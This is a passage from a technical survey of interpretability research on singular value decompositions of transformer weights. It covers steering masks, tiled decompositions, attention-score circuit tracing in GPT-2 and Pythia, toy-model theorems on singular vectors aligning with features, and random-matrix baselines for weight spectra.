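| Layer 11, head 7, first | herself, her, hers | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.00001 |

The last component is almost equally active for both genders, although its weights alone would make it the obvious candidate for choosing "she", with by far the largest singular value and an unmistakable label. Between "he" and "she" prompts, the amount it writes changes by about $22.07 \times 0.019 \approx 0.4$. The change for the top component of head 9 in layer 10 is about 20 times as large, at $9.15 \times 0.925 \approx 8.5$. The larger component still adds a big, almost constant amount of its write direction to both kinds of prompt. Its mask can be near zero because the second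 prompt supplies about the same amount when the mask turns the component off.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether these directions could change the model's answer. For each gendered component, they replaced its activation with the average for the opposite gender and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. Without scaling, this switched 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the change raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and multiplying it by five switched all predictions in both directions. The complete control the paper reports therefore requires changes larger than the model's normal difference in activation between the two kinds of prompt.

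The test also acts on the final residual stream, so it bypasses every later layer. Adding a large multiple of a direction that the output matrix maps to "she" should raise the score of "she" almost by definition. The result at normal strength is more informative, because realistic changes in a few components reversed most "he" predictions.

Like every method that chooses among singular vectors, the masks can turn components up or down but can't rotate them, so if the model uses a direction halfway between two singular vectors, the mask has to keep both. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that they studied only GPT-2 Small on simple tasks. They say the masks do better than keeping the largest singular values or a random selection, but give no figures.

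### Cutting a matrix into tiles

The results so far come from the SVD of a whole matrix, but Manvi and Tajreen mainly propose cutting the matrix into blocks of neighbouring columns, called *tiles*, and decomposing each tile separately. Each column corresponds to one of the layer's inputs, so a tile responds to only some of the inputs but can write anywhere in the output. By default, they use tiles of 512 columns and keep the top two components of each. Each MLP output matrix in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 columns, which gives 18 tiles and 36 components. Each attention output matrix has 2,048 columns, which gives 4 tiles and 8 components.

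To compare tiling with an ordinary SVD, Manvi and Tajreen ran the model on WikiText and measured the share of the layer's output along each write direction. They divided the squared component along the direction by the squared length of the output, averaged this over 16,384 tokens, and subtracted the share for a random direction. Tiling scored much higher. In layer 12, the mean for the MLP was 0.122 with tiling and 0.015 with the SVD, and the mean for attention was 0.202 with tiling and 0.090 with the SVD. They conclude that a single SVD is a poor summary of where these layers write.

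However, the comparison favours tiling. The write directions of a whole matrix are perpendicular to each other, so their shares add up to at most 1, and the mean share is at most 0.125 for 8 directions and about 0.028 for 36. Write directions from different tiles can overlap, so this limit doesn't apply to them. If all 36 tiled components wrote in one direction that held 12% of the output, the mean would be 0.12, although together they would cover only that 12%. Under the default settings, the 8 directions from the ordinary SVD of the attention matrix summarize its output in layer 12 fairly well, covering about 72% of it ($8 \times 0.090 = 0.72$).

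Tiling also depends on arbitrary features of how a model is stored. Reordering an MLP's neurons, along with the matching rows and columns of its weights, doesn't change what the model computes, or the write directions and singular values of the whole output matrix, but it can put different neurons in each tile. For attention, tiling the output matrix without the value matrix makes the components depend again on the coordinates inside each head, which can be changed without changing what the head computes. Manvi and Tajreen identify each component with "the weight rule itself", but two copies of a model that compute the same function can have different tiled components.

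Manvi and Tajreen report that tiling passed their tests on all 182 matrices they examined, seven in each of 26 layers. Some of the criteria were lenient. The steering test required a rank correlation of only 0.05, or a similarly small overlap between the top tokens, and didn't count in the first six layers. The value matrix and the MLP input matrix whose output the gate multiplies failed in their original form, so they replaced these with "effective" versions calculated from the WikiText activations. For the MLP, they multiplied each neuron's weights by its average gate value, and for attention they fitted a linear map from the layer's input to the values after attention had mixed them. Both versions passed, but 52 of the 182 results therefore describe weights adjusted to a particular sample of text.

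## Decomposing the weights that direct attention

An attention head's QK matrix takes two tokens and returns a single number, the attention score, which may be why Millidge and Black's token labels rarely worked for it. Substituting its SVD into the score gives

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j),$$

where $x_i$ is the destination token and $x_j$ is a source token. Each term multiplies two amounts, so it is large only if the destination token contains $u_k$ and the source token contains $v_k$. A singular pair of a QK matrix therefore describes a match between a query and a key.

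Suppose a component has a singular value of 3, the destination token contains 2 units of $u_k$, and three source tokens contain 4, −1 and 0 units of $v_k$. The component adds 24, −6 and 0 to their scores and favours the first token. If the destination token contains −2 units instead, the contributions become −24, 6 and 0, and the component favours the second. Only differences between source tokens matter, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. If every source token contained 5 units of $v_k$, the component would have no effect on attention, however large its singular value.

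The formula has to change slightly for real models. GPT-2 adds a bias to its queries and keys. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) includes this bias in the QK matrix by appending a 1 to each token vector and an extra row and column to the matrix. Most recent models use rotary position encodings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys inside the head by angles that depend on the tokens' positions, so the effective QK matrix changes with the distance between the tokens. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* shows that, under mild assumptions, one can apply the rotation to the token vectors instead and keep a single matrix per head. The amount of $v_k$ in a token then depends on its position as well as its content.

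### Low-rank channels between heads

A head's attention depends on what earlier heads wrote to the stream. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for these connections between heads in the weights of GPT-2 Small. They started from a circuit that other researchers had already mapped, which performs the name task described earlier, where John gives a drink to Mary and the model has to supply her name. *Name mover* heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. *Duplicate-token* heads detect that John appears twice, and *inhibition* heads use this to turn the name movers' attention away from John.

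"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) proposed a *composition score* for such connections. The score is the Frobenius norm of the product of the earlier head's OV matrix and the matrix that reads from it, divided by the norms of the two matrices. In GPT-2 Small, Merullo and colleagues found that pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. The scores distinguished the interacting pairs much more clearly when computed with one singular component of the earlier head at a time.

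A short calculation shows why this helps. Let $a_k$ be the earlier head's write directions and $s_k$ their singular values. If the later head reads them through its query, the score for one component is $c_k = \lVert W_{QK}^\top a_k\rVert / \lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F$, in which $s_k$ cancels. The score for the whole head satisfies

$$\text{score}^2 = \frac{\sum_k s_k^2\, c_k^2}{\sum_k s_k^2},$$

a weighted average. Suppose all 64 singular values are equal, one component scores 0.5 and the others score 0.1. The whole head then scores about 0.117, which is hard to tell apart from the 0.1 of a head with no special component.

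One component of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) scored five standard deviations above the head's average in its connection to name mover 9.9. The other inhibition heads also had a single dominant component, and duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to them mainly through two components. The researchers tried one case where a later head reads through its *key* and found no such low-rank channel.

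To test the channels, they deleted one component at a time and measured the name mover's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the other name. Deleting the highest-scoring component of an inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, although it had little effect for head 7.3. They also replaced a head's output with a multiple of one write direction. For a component of head 8.10, multiples of one sign moved attention away from the first name and multiples of the other sign away from the second, regardless of which name was correct. The component seems to carry a name's position in a list rather than its identity.

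Merullo and colleagues tested longer lists by giving the model a set of objects, repeating all but one in a different order, and asking for the missing one. Setting three inhibition components to suitable values raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly the unedited model's accuracy with four. The researchers chose the values according to the position of the correct answer, so the result shows that the channel can select an item but doesn't provide a way to improve the model at the task.

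Directions with large singular values still dominate the composition score when it is applied to whole matrices. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) removes the singular values. Its projection kernel compares the subspace one head writes to with the subspace another reads from, by summing the squared cosines of the angles between them. Two identical 64-dimensional subspaces score 64, and two random ones in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would score about $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$. The highest kernel scores linked more of the heads in the known circuit than the highest composition scores did. Over all pairs the two measures agreed well, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89, but among pairs in the top 3% of either measure the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of that drop is an artefact, because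 selecting pairs this way lowers the correlation by itself. The kernel has the opposite weakness from the composition score, since it counts a direction that a head barely uses as much as its strongest one.

### Tracing a circuit from one score

Weights show which channels exist, but the model may use only some of them on a given sentence. Franco and Crovella therefore decomposed the scores that GPT-2 Small's heads assign to particular pairs of tokens. They expected a head that tests for a few specific properties to get most of its score from a few of its 64 components.

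To choose the components, they treated the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise and kept the rest. For example, if the terms are 9, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four are noise, since they sum to −1. The first two sum to 14, close to the full score of 13.

When a head put more than half its attention on one token, this rule usually kept 20 or fewer components, and often only two or three. The number varied with the head's function. A head that attends to the previous token used mainly one component, inhibition head 8.6 used about six, and duplicate-token head 3.0 used a wide range, as expected for a head that must compare whole tokens. The sets were similarly small for unrelated texts. The selected components weren't simply those with the largest singular values, so truncating the QK matrix would not have found them.

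The next step is to find out which earlier heads supplied the selected directions. If an earlier head adds the vector $o$ to the destination token, Franco and Crovella measure its contribution as

$$\sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; u_k \cdot o,$$

where $S$ is the set of selected components. For the source token they use $v_k$ instead. They keep the smallest group of earlier heads that supplies 70% of the total, then repeat the procedure for each of those heads. Starting from three name movers and running 256 sentences, they obtained a graph whose most frequent connections included 21 heads. Of the 16 heads in the known circuit that the trace could have reached, it found 11, which gives a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69. Some of the ten extra heads may be real members of the circuit that earlier work missed. Tracing with the full residual stream instead of the selected directions gave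 an unusable graph.

Removing a traced signal usually made the model worse at the task, and strengthening it usually made the model better, even though the edits hardly changed the residual stream (cosine similarities were generally above 0.999). Some removals, however, improved the model's answer despite lowering a name mover's attention to its token. The trace left out MLPs and any contribution that lowered a score.

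The 2024 method analyzes one score at a time, but attention depends on how that score compares with the others. To address this, Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, looked for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head wouldn't have attended to the token if those components hadn't written to that subspace. To keep the calculation linear, they replaced attention with *relative attention*, the score of the chosen token minus the average score of the others.

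Relative attention is a conservative substitute for a token's share of attention. A token that gets more than an equal share always has positive relative attention, but a token with positive relative attention can get less than an equal share. With scores of 1, 2 and −6, for example, the first token has a relative attention of 3 but gets only 27% of the attention, less than an equal third. A method that removes signals until relative attention reaches zero can therefore remove more than necessary.

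*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits* fixes this by working directly with the softmax output. It also treats each combination of one earlier component and one singular direction as a separate candidate signal, whereas the 2025 method chose components and directions independently. It ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on attention and removes them one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. On the name task, this reduced the average circuit from 7,086 connections to 215 in Gemma 2 2B and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 Small. Most of the remaining signals use only one singular direction.

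The smaller circuits made it practical to compare sentences. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit depended strongly on the order of the names, so averaging over many sentences would have mixed several mechanisms. Across four languages, the models' circuits for the same task used many of the same heads but often different signals.

### A toy model with an attention head

These methods work best if a head's singular vectors match features that the model uses. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when to expect such a match. They started from the 2022 toy model of superposition, which compresses features into fewer dimensions and then recovers them. Each feature is present with some probability and has a random strength between 0 and 1. A token is the sum of the feature vectors, weighted by their strengths.

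The setup also includes an attention head that compares one query token with several key tokens. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ in the query and feature $j$ has strength $g_j$ in the key, the target score is $\sum_{ij} T_{ij} f_i g_j$. The experimenter chooses $T_{ij}$, making it large for pairs of features that should attract attention. Training adjusts the feature vectors and the head's weights together to recover the features accurately and match the target attention.

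The smallest example has 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without an attention head, the features formed ten pairs, one per dimension, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. The researchers then trained a head to attend when feature 0 is in the query and feature 1 is in the key. The resulting QK matrix had only one large singular value, with its left singular vector along feature 0 and its right singular vector along feature 1. Features 0 and 1 also became perpendicular to all the others, which left 18 features to share eight dimensions.

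A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 attended pairs, with target strengths falling steadily from 26 to 7. All 40 features in these pairs lined up with singular vectors, and the singular values were in the same order as the target strengths. The 40 features also became nearly perpendicular to the other 60. If they were exactly perpendicular to each other and to the other 60, those 60 would have to fit into the remaining ten dimensions.

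In a run with four attended pairs, the first left singular vector settled on its feature after about 1,500 training steps. The second kept moving until about step 4,000, after which its feature shifted abruptly. The attention loss appears to draw singular vectors towards features, while the reconstruction loss appears to push the features apart.

The results held for different head sizes, numbers of features, context lengths and random seeds, and for a hundredfold range of weights on the attention loss. They were more sensitive to how often features occur. By default, each feature was present 52% of the time, so a typical token contained about ten of the 20 features. Alignment failed once this dropped to about 4%, which Franco and colleagues attribute to attended pairs occurring too rarely to learn from. Many features in a language model are probably rarer than that, but a language model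 is also trained on far more data.

Alignment also held with RoPE in a small test of four attended pairs, three with target scores that didn't depend on position and one with a score that varied with distance. All four aligned with the singular vectors of the matrix for zero distance. The features whose scores didn't depend on position ended up in the parts of the head that rotate slowly, where position makes little difference.

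### The theorem for one attended pair

The paper's main theorem covers a head that attends to a single pair, with the features held fixed. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the unit-length features that can appear in the query token, and $y_1, \dots, y_N$ those that can appear in the key tokens. Each is present independently with probability $p$, and a token is the plain sum of the features present. Define

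$$\Sigma_X = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top, \qquad \Sigma_Y = \sum_i y_i y_i^\top .$$

These are called the feature covariances. Under these assumptions, the covariance of the query tokens is $p(1-p)\,\Sigma_X$, so the two differ only by a constant factor.

If the head should attend when $x_1$ is in the query and $y_1$ is in the key, the theorem states that training leads to the rank-one matrix

$$W_{QK}^\star = \alpha\,\big(\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1\big)\big(\Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1\big)^\top, \qquad \alpha > 0 .$$

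The learned singular vectors are therefore proportional to the inverse feature covariance times the features. They equal the features only in special cases.

For example, take the feature $x_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and the covariance $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$. The inverse covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(0.25, 1)$, so the singular vector is proportional to $(0.25, 1)$. Its cosine with the feature is

$$\frac{0.25 + 1}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt{0.25^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.86,$$

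an angle of about 31 degrees. Other features cause more interference along the first coordinate, so the head relies mainly on the second to detect $x_1$. A researcher who took the singular vector for the feature would conclude that the feature hardly involves the first coordinate, when in fact it involves both equally. Multiplying $(0.25, 1)$ by the covariance gives $(1, 1)$ and recovers the right direction, but this takes an estimate of the covariance, which the weights don't contain.

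The gap can be larger. If the largest variance is $\kappa$ times the smallest, the cosine can fall to $2\sqrt\kappa/(1+\kappa)$, which is 0.8 when $\kappa$ is 4 and 0.2 when $\kappa$ is 100.

The singular vector equals the feature, up to length and sign, exactly when the feature is an eigenvector of the covariance. This happens for every feature if the covariance is a multiple of the identity, as it is for the pentagon. It also happens for a feature perpendicular to all the others, because then $\Sigma_X x_1 = x_1$. Training the toy model moves the attended features towards this perpendicular case.

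In the proof, the loss compares the trained head's attention with that of a "teacher" head and is lowest only when the two match on every input. When they match, their scores differ at most by a constant for each query. Because the tokens vary in every direction, the two QK matrices must then be identical. The proof thus shows that the trained head copies the teacher. Franco and colleagues define the teacher's QK matrix as the matrix in the theorem, so the inverse covariances come from that definition.

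That definition is reasonable. Ideally, the head's score would be 1 for the pair $(x_1, y_1)$ and 0 for every other pair of features, but with more features than dimensions, usually no matrix achieves this. The teacher is the least-squares approximation to those ideal scores. The proof does not fully establish the paper's informal version of the theorem, in which the target score is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. The toy runs are better evidence on this point, since their targets depend on the feature strengths and involve no inverse covariance.

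The other assumptions are also strong: the head has unlimited training data, its matrix can have any rank, both covariances are invertible, and features occur independently. In real text, many features occur together.

A second theorem shows that alignment is approximately preserved if the covariances are close to a multiple of the identity. Write $\Sigma_X = \frac{N}{D}(I + E_X)$, where $D$ is the number of dimensions, and similarly for $\Sigma_Y$. If $E_X$ and $E_Y$ have equal spectral norms, the bound is informative only when that norm is below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues used the 24,576 directions of a sparse autoencoder at each layer as a stand-in for GPT-2's real features and found norms between 10 and 55, so the theorem gives no guarantee for GPT-2.

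To see what happens at such values, they fixed 20 features in a 10-dimensional toy model, stretched one random direction and trained only the head. The average cosine between a feature and the closest singular vector stayed above 0.75, even near the top of GPT-2's range. That is better than the bound suggests, but a random direction in ten dimensions already has an average cosine of about 0.6 with the closest of ten perpendicular vectors. Multiplying the singular vectors by the covariance improved the match considerably, as the first theorem predicts.

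### What has to be perpendicular

With several attended pairs, alignment requires a well-behaved covariance and also requires the query features to be perpendicular to each other, because the singular vectors that must match them are. The same applies to the key features.

Consider two query features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are 60 degrees apart, each paired with one of two perpendicular key features, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Suppose the head has learned

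$$W_{QK} = x_1 y_1^\top + x_2 y_2^\top .$$

The matrix's left singular vectors lie along $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, with singular values of about 1.22 and 0.71. The leading vector is 30 degrees from both features. If $x_1$ is in the query and $y_1$ is in the key, the score is 1, and the decomposition splits this one feature pair's score into 0.75 from the leading component and 0.25 from the other.

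Franco and colleagues' third theorem gives a reason for features to become perpendicular. It holds the QK matrix fixed, assumes one pair has already aligned, and adds a penalty for overlap between the key features $y_1$ and $y_2$. If $y_2$ can be perpendicular to $y_1$ without making attention worse, the best solution makes them perpendicular, which follows fairly directly from the penalty. The theorem covers only two features on each side, so it doesn't show that a real model has enough room for all the features it represents.

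GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, each with up to 64 singular pairs. That makes up to 9,216 pairs, but the stream has only 768 dimensions, so the query features for all these pairs can't be perpendicular to one another unless heads share most of them. More plausibly, the features important to one head are nearly perpendicular to each other but overlap with features that matter elsewhere. The 2024 paper suggests something similar. But those other features still affect the covariance, and through it the singular vectors.

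A single head can also have more attended pairs than dimensions. In toy runs with five dimensions and up to ten pairs, the pairs with the highest targets kept their own singular vectors, and the rest shared the singular vector with the smallest singular value. Because of this sharing, the head could confuse features from different pairs.

### Sparse scores as evidence

Nobody knows GPT-2's true features, so researchers can't check alignment there directly. Franco and colleagues test a prediction instead. If features align with singular vectors and only a few relevant features are present, a few components should supply most of the relative attention. They call this *sparse attention decomposition*, and measure it for $n$ contributions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ by

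$$S = \frac{\left(\frac1n \sum_k |c_k|\right)^2}{\frac1n \sum_k c_k^2}.$$

$S$ is 1 if all contributions have the same size and $1/n$ if only one is non-zero. In the toy model, $S$ fell during training when attended features were present and stayed much higher when they were absent.

The language-model test used checkpoints of Pythia-160M, one sentence from the name task and 12 heads that earlier work had identified as part of the circuit. On average, $S$ fell during training much as it had in the toy model, though some heads showed little change. By the end, one to four components were typically enough to account for a head's relative attention. Most heads in the trained GPT-2, tested on 128 sentences, also needed few components. The largest contributions often came from components with some of the smallest singular values.

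The count of components is weaker evidence than it seems. It is the size of the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches the total, and negative terms cancel many of the positive ones in that total, so a few large terms can be enough. If the 64 terms were random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their total would often be around 8, and the largest five would typically reach it.

Franco and colleagues ran a better control for the measure $S$. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors and left the singular values unchanged, the fall in $S$ disappeared. A few large singular values therefore can't explain the sparsity, and the trained directions must have some special relation to the activations. But the rotation also produces a different QK matrix, with different scores. A closer control would keep the trained matrix and its scores, but change coordinates inside the head to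 divide each score among 64 terms differently.

Even a perfectly sparse score doesn't establish that the singular vectors align with individual features. In the 60-degree example, when both query features and both key features are present, the leading component supplies the entire score of 3, although its left singular vector matches neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ nearly always occur together, one could reasonably call their sum a feature, but a sparse score doesn't show whether they do. Franco and colleagues also raise the possibility that some singular vectors follow directions that many features share because of anisotropy. Such directions could also produce sparse scores.

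The toy model's scores were not sparse when the attended features were absent, but the 2024 study found that GPT-2's heads use a small, consistent set of components even when they are *not* attending to a token. Franco and Crovella suggest that strongly negative terms help prevent attention, which the toy model's targets never required. Sparse scores are some evidence of alignment, but they would also appear if singular vectors matched common combinations of features.

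Testing what the directions respond to is more informative. For name mover head 9.9, Franco and Crovella took the 12 components it used most often and measured how much of each token's vector lay in the space spanned by their source directions. This measure cleanly separated names from other words, but it tests the 12-dimensional space as a whole rather than any single direction.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits* tested individual signals on a larger scale, all of them from sentences in the name task. A language model briefly described each signal from the text passages that activated it most, and a judge model checked whether the description fitted those passages better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three models. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and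 0.60 respectively, compared with a published 0.76 for sparse autoencoder features.

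## What the sizes of a weight matrix's singular values show

A large singular value doesn't make a component important, as the pronoun task in GPT-2 Small showed. The singular values can still give some idea of what training has done to a matrix, but only when compared with a baseline. This is usually a matrix of random numbers, because weights start out random.

### The spectrum of a random matrix

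Take a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m \le n$, and fill it with independent random numbers that have mean zero and standard deviation $s$. If the matrix is large, its singular values $\nu$ closely follow the *Marchenko–Pastur law*, which has the density

$$P(\nu) = \frac{1}{\pi m s^2 \nu}\sqrt{(\nu_+^2 - \nu^2)(\nu^2 - \nu_-^2)}, \qquad \nu_\pm = s\left(\sqrt n \pm \sqrt m\right),$$

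between the edges $\nu_-$ and $\nu_+$, and zero outside them.

The MLP matrices of BERT, an early transformer, are 768 × 3,072, and their entries have a standard deviation of 0.02 before training. The square roots of 3,072 and 768 differ by about 27.71 and add up to about 83.14, so the edges are $0.02 \times 27.71 \approx 0.55$ and $0.02 \times 83.14 \approx 1.66$. In a matrix of this size, the smallest and largest singular values are typically within 1% of the edges.

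The range of singular values comes from small overlaps between the rows. Each row has 3,072 entries and a length close to $0.02 \times 55.43 \approx 1.11$. If the 768 rows were exactly perpendicular, every singular value would be about 1.11. Two random rows have a typical cosine of only about 0.018, but the overlaps among 768 rows add up and spread the singular values from about 0.55 to 1.66. The largest is therefore three times the smallest even though the matrix has no structure, so a steadily falling spectrum is not evidence of learning.

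The edges also depend on the matrix's shape. For a square 768 × 768 matrix with the same standard deviation, they are zero and 1.11. Very small singular values are therefore normal in a square matrix, but a value of 0.1 would be an outlier in a 768 × 3,072 matrix.

Martin and Mahoney applied this baseline to trained networks. In work published in 2021, they tracked the spectra of image-recognition models during training. With Peng, they later suggested that large outliers are a sign of a well-trained matrix, which would make it possible to judge a model's quality without test data. Staats and colleagues similarly use the law as a zero-information hypothesis, treating agreement with it as evidence of randomness and departures from it as evidence of learning.

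### What an outlier proves

The law assumes that the entries are independent and have the same variance. A singular value well outside the edges shows that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but a learned feature is only one of several possible causes.

Unequal row scales alone can produce outliers. Suppose half the rows of the BERT-sized matrix have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other half 0.0265, so that the overall standard deviation is still 0.02. The larger rows on their own have singular values up to 1.99, and the smaller rows have singular values down to 0.36. The full matrix's largest singular value must be at least 1.99 and its smallest at most 0.36, so it has outliers at both ends even though its entries are all independent. Training often makes some neurons' weights larger than others'. This is a real change, but in the lengths of the rows rather than in any pattern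 within them. A random matrix with the same row and column lengths would be a fairer baseline.

*Weight decay*, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, shifts the whole spectrum. If it halved every weight, the singular values would run from 0.28 to 0.83, and many would fall below the original lower edge. To allow for this, Staats and colleagues compute the edges from each trained matrix's own variance, but outliers distort that estimate. Adding a single component with a singular value of 10 to the random matrix raises the squared Frobenius norm from 944 to about 1,044, the estimated standard deviation by 5%, and the lower edge from 0.55 to 0.58. About seven of the 768 singular values then lie below the edge, although the addition has hardly changed them. Estimating the variance from only the middle of the spectrum would avoid most of this distortion.

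An outlier can also reflect the data more than the task. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is an error signal multiplied by the input vector, so updates build up along directions that many inputs share. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) finds that the gradient of a network's inner weights is generally close to a rank-two matrix, and that the leading eigenvector of the data covariance drives one of its two main components. The strength of that component depends on the loss, the activation function, the scaling of the network and the regularisation. In a transformer with massive activations, an outlier in the weights could therefore have the same source as the misleading first principal component.

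The optimiser also affects the singular values. According to a remark in the forum discussion *a conceptor by any other name*, the singular values of a weight update normally decay smoothly, but the Muon optimiser amplifies the small ones and suppresses the large ones until the spectrum is nearly flat. Two models that learn the same task with different optimisers could therefore have quite different spectra.

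A matrix with no outliers may still contain learned structure. Suppose training only adds a rank-one component to a random matrix. According to a standard result in random matrix theory, the component produces an outlier only if its strength exceeds $s\,(mn)^{1/4}$, which is 0.78 for the BERT-sized matrix. A component with a strength of 1 produces a singular value of about 1.71, just beyond the edge of the bulk at 1.66, but the corresponding singular vectors have cosines of only about 0.69 and 0.53 with the directions that training added.

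The law doesn't apply to products such as the OV and QK matrices, because the entries of a product aren't independent even if both factors are random. In *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2026) prove that the law also fails for the squared singular values of the matrix of attention weights between tokens, which is computed using the QK matrix. Their query and key weights are random, so learning can't be the cause. For a product, it is safer to multiply random matrices of the same shapes as its factors and compute the spectrum of the result.

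Researchers often summarize a spectrum with a single number. One example is the *stable rank*, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. It is about 341 for the random matrix above, and adding the component with a singular value of 10 lowers it to about 10. *Dispelling the Curse of Singularities* (2026) uses the stable rank to track a simultaneous collapse in the rank of weights and representations, and links this collapse to unstable training. Such a measure can warn of a problem, but neither it nor the full spectrum contains information about the directions of the singular vectors. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that roughly matching a pretrained model's singular values does not reliably improve training, while reusing the pretrained weights themselves remains competitive.

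### The spectra of BERT, Pythia and Llama

Staats and colleagues compared the trained models BERT, Pythia 410M and Llama 3.1 8B with the law. The table shows where they found outliers in the tenth block of Pythia and Llama.

| Matrix | Pythia 410M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Above the range | Above the range |
| Key and value | Above the range | Above and below |
| Attention output | None of note | None of note |
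| MLP input | Above and below | Below |
| MLP output | Above and below | None below |

Unlike Pythia's, Llama's key and value matrices are not square, so their singular values have a lower edge above zero and can have outliers below it. In Pythia, block 20 had many more large singular values than the earlier block 2, which the researchers attribute to stronger gradients near the output.

They conclude that attention output matrices learn less than query matrices and stay closer to their random starting values. Comparing the output and value matrices takes some care because only their product affects what a head does, so some of what the head learned in training could appear as outliers in either matrix.

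### Overlap with the activations

To find out whether the outliers have anything to do with the data, Staats and colleagues compared each read direction $v_k$ with the principal components $f_j$ of the layer's inputs. They computed

$$O_k = \max_j\, |v_k \cdot f_j| .$$

$O_k$ is 1 if the read direction coincides with some principal component, whatever their signs.

The paper gives no chance level, but we can estimate one. In 768 dimensions, the cosines between a random unit vector and 768 perpendicular axes are roughly normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. The largest is typically about 3.4 standard deviations from zero, so the chance level is about 0.12. The best of 768 random vectors would reach only about 0.18. In Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the chance level is about 0.06.

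In BERT's tenth block, the overlap for the MLP input matrix exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in between. Pythia's attention output matrix, whose singular values all lay inside the range, had negligible overlap. Llama's query matrix had a few large outliers, and their read directions also overlapped with the activations. The pattern had exceptions in Pythia's block 15, where the leading directions of the attention output matrix overlapped with the activations but the smallest directions of the MLP output matrix did not.

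In Pythia's tenth block, the weight matrices' singular directions did not overlap with the activations at the start of training. After only 1,000 updates, the leading directions of every type of matrix had begun to line up with the activations. The attention output matrix later lost much of this overlap, while the query, key and value matrices gained more. In the MLP matrices, the directions with the smallest singular values began to overlap with the activations only late in training.

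These overlaps are far above chance, so the outliers are somewhat related to the data. But an overlap of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so the principal component accounts for only a quarter of the read direction's squared length. We would also expect the fast early alignment from gradients that build up along common input directions, whether or not those directions are useful.

$O_k$ is a maximum over all the components, so it doesn't show which component matched. A small singular value means that the layer suppresses something common in its inputs if the matching component has high variance, and something rare if it has low variance. Two decompositions with high overlap therefore share directions but may rank them differently, as in the three-coordinate layer discussed earlier, where every overlap equals 1.

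### Removing a tenth of the spectrum

A more direct test is to delete part of the spectrum and see how well the model still performs. Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups, or deciles. They set one decile to zero in every matrix of a given type, such as all of Pythia's query matrices, and measured the rise in *perplexity* on BookCorpus. Perplexity is the exponential of the model's average loss per token, so a rise means worse predictions.

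Removing the largest decile of singular values did serious damage for every type of matrix. For the query, key and value matrices, removing smaller singular values did less damage. The attention output matrices were less sensitive, and only a few of their singular values had much effect. Surprisingly, removing the smallest decile from the MLP matrices did more damage than removing a decile from the middle.

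The shape of these matrices explains part of this. In a random 768 × 3,072 matrix, the smallest tenth of the singular values runs from about 0.55 to 0.70 and contains about 3% of the squared Frobenius norm, compared with about 0.08% in a random square matrix. The smallest singular values of a wide matrix are therefore still fairly large, and deleting them changes the matrix appreciably. Shape can't be the whole explanation, though, because the middle deciles contain even more of the norm and matter less.

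A component's effect on the layer's output depends on the inputs as well as on its singular value. Suppose a layer has one component with a singular value of 0.6 whose read direction has a variance of 100 in the inputs, and another with a singular value of 1 and a variance of 1. Deleting the first adds $0.6^2 \times 100 = 36$ to the layer's average squared error, while deleting the second adds 1. This is why some compression methods weight the truncation by the activations. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Staats and colleagues add a linear random-matrix model to explain how singular vectors with small singular values can carry more information than those with larger ones.

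The study also shows that the random-looking part of a matrix can be useful. An appendix to the February 2025 version describes two networks trained to classify small images. One trained normally and reached 53% accuracy. The other trained in a "lazy" regime, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values, and reached 44%. Deleting the smallest 20% of the singular values in the middle layers had almost no effect on the normal network's accuracy but significantly reduced the lazy network's.

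In a second comparison, the researchers froze the first two layers of one network at their random values and trained only the later ones. They then deleted singular values in those two layers until their sum had fallen by 80%. The network's accuracy dropped to chance, whereas a fully trained network treated the same way still reached 50%. The frozen layers had learned nothing, but the later layers had been trained on their output and depended on its details. A spectrum that matches the Marchenko–Pastur law is therefore some evidence that training left a matrix unchanged, but the model may still need that matrix.

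### Small singular values and fine-tuning

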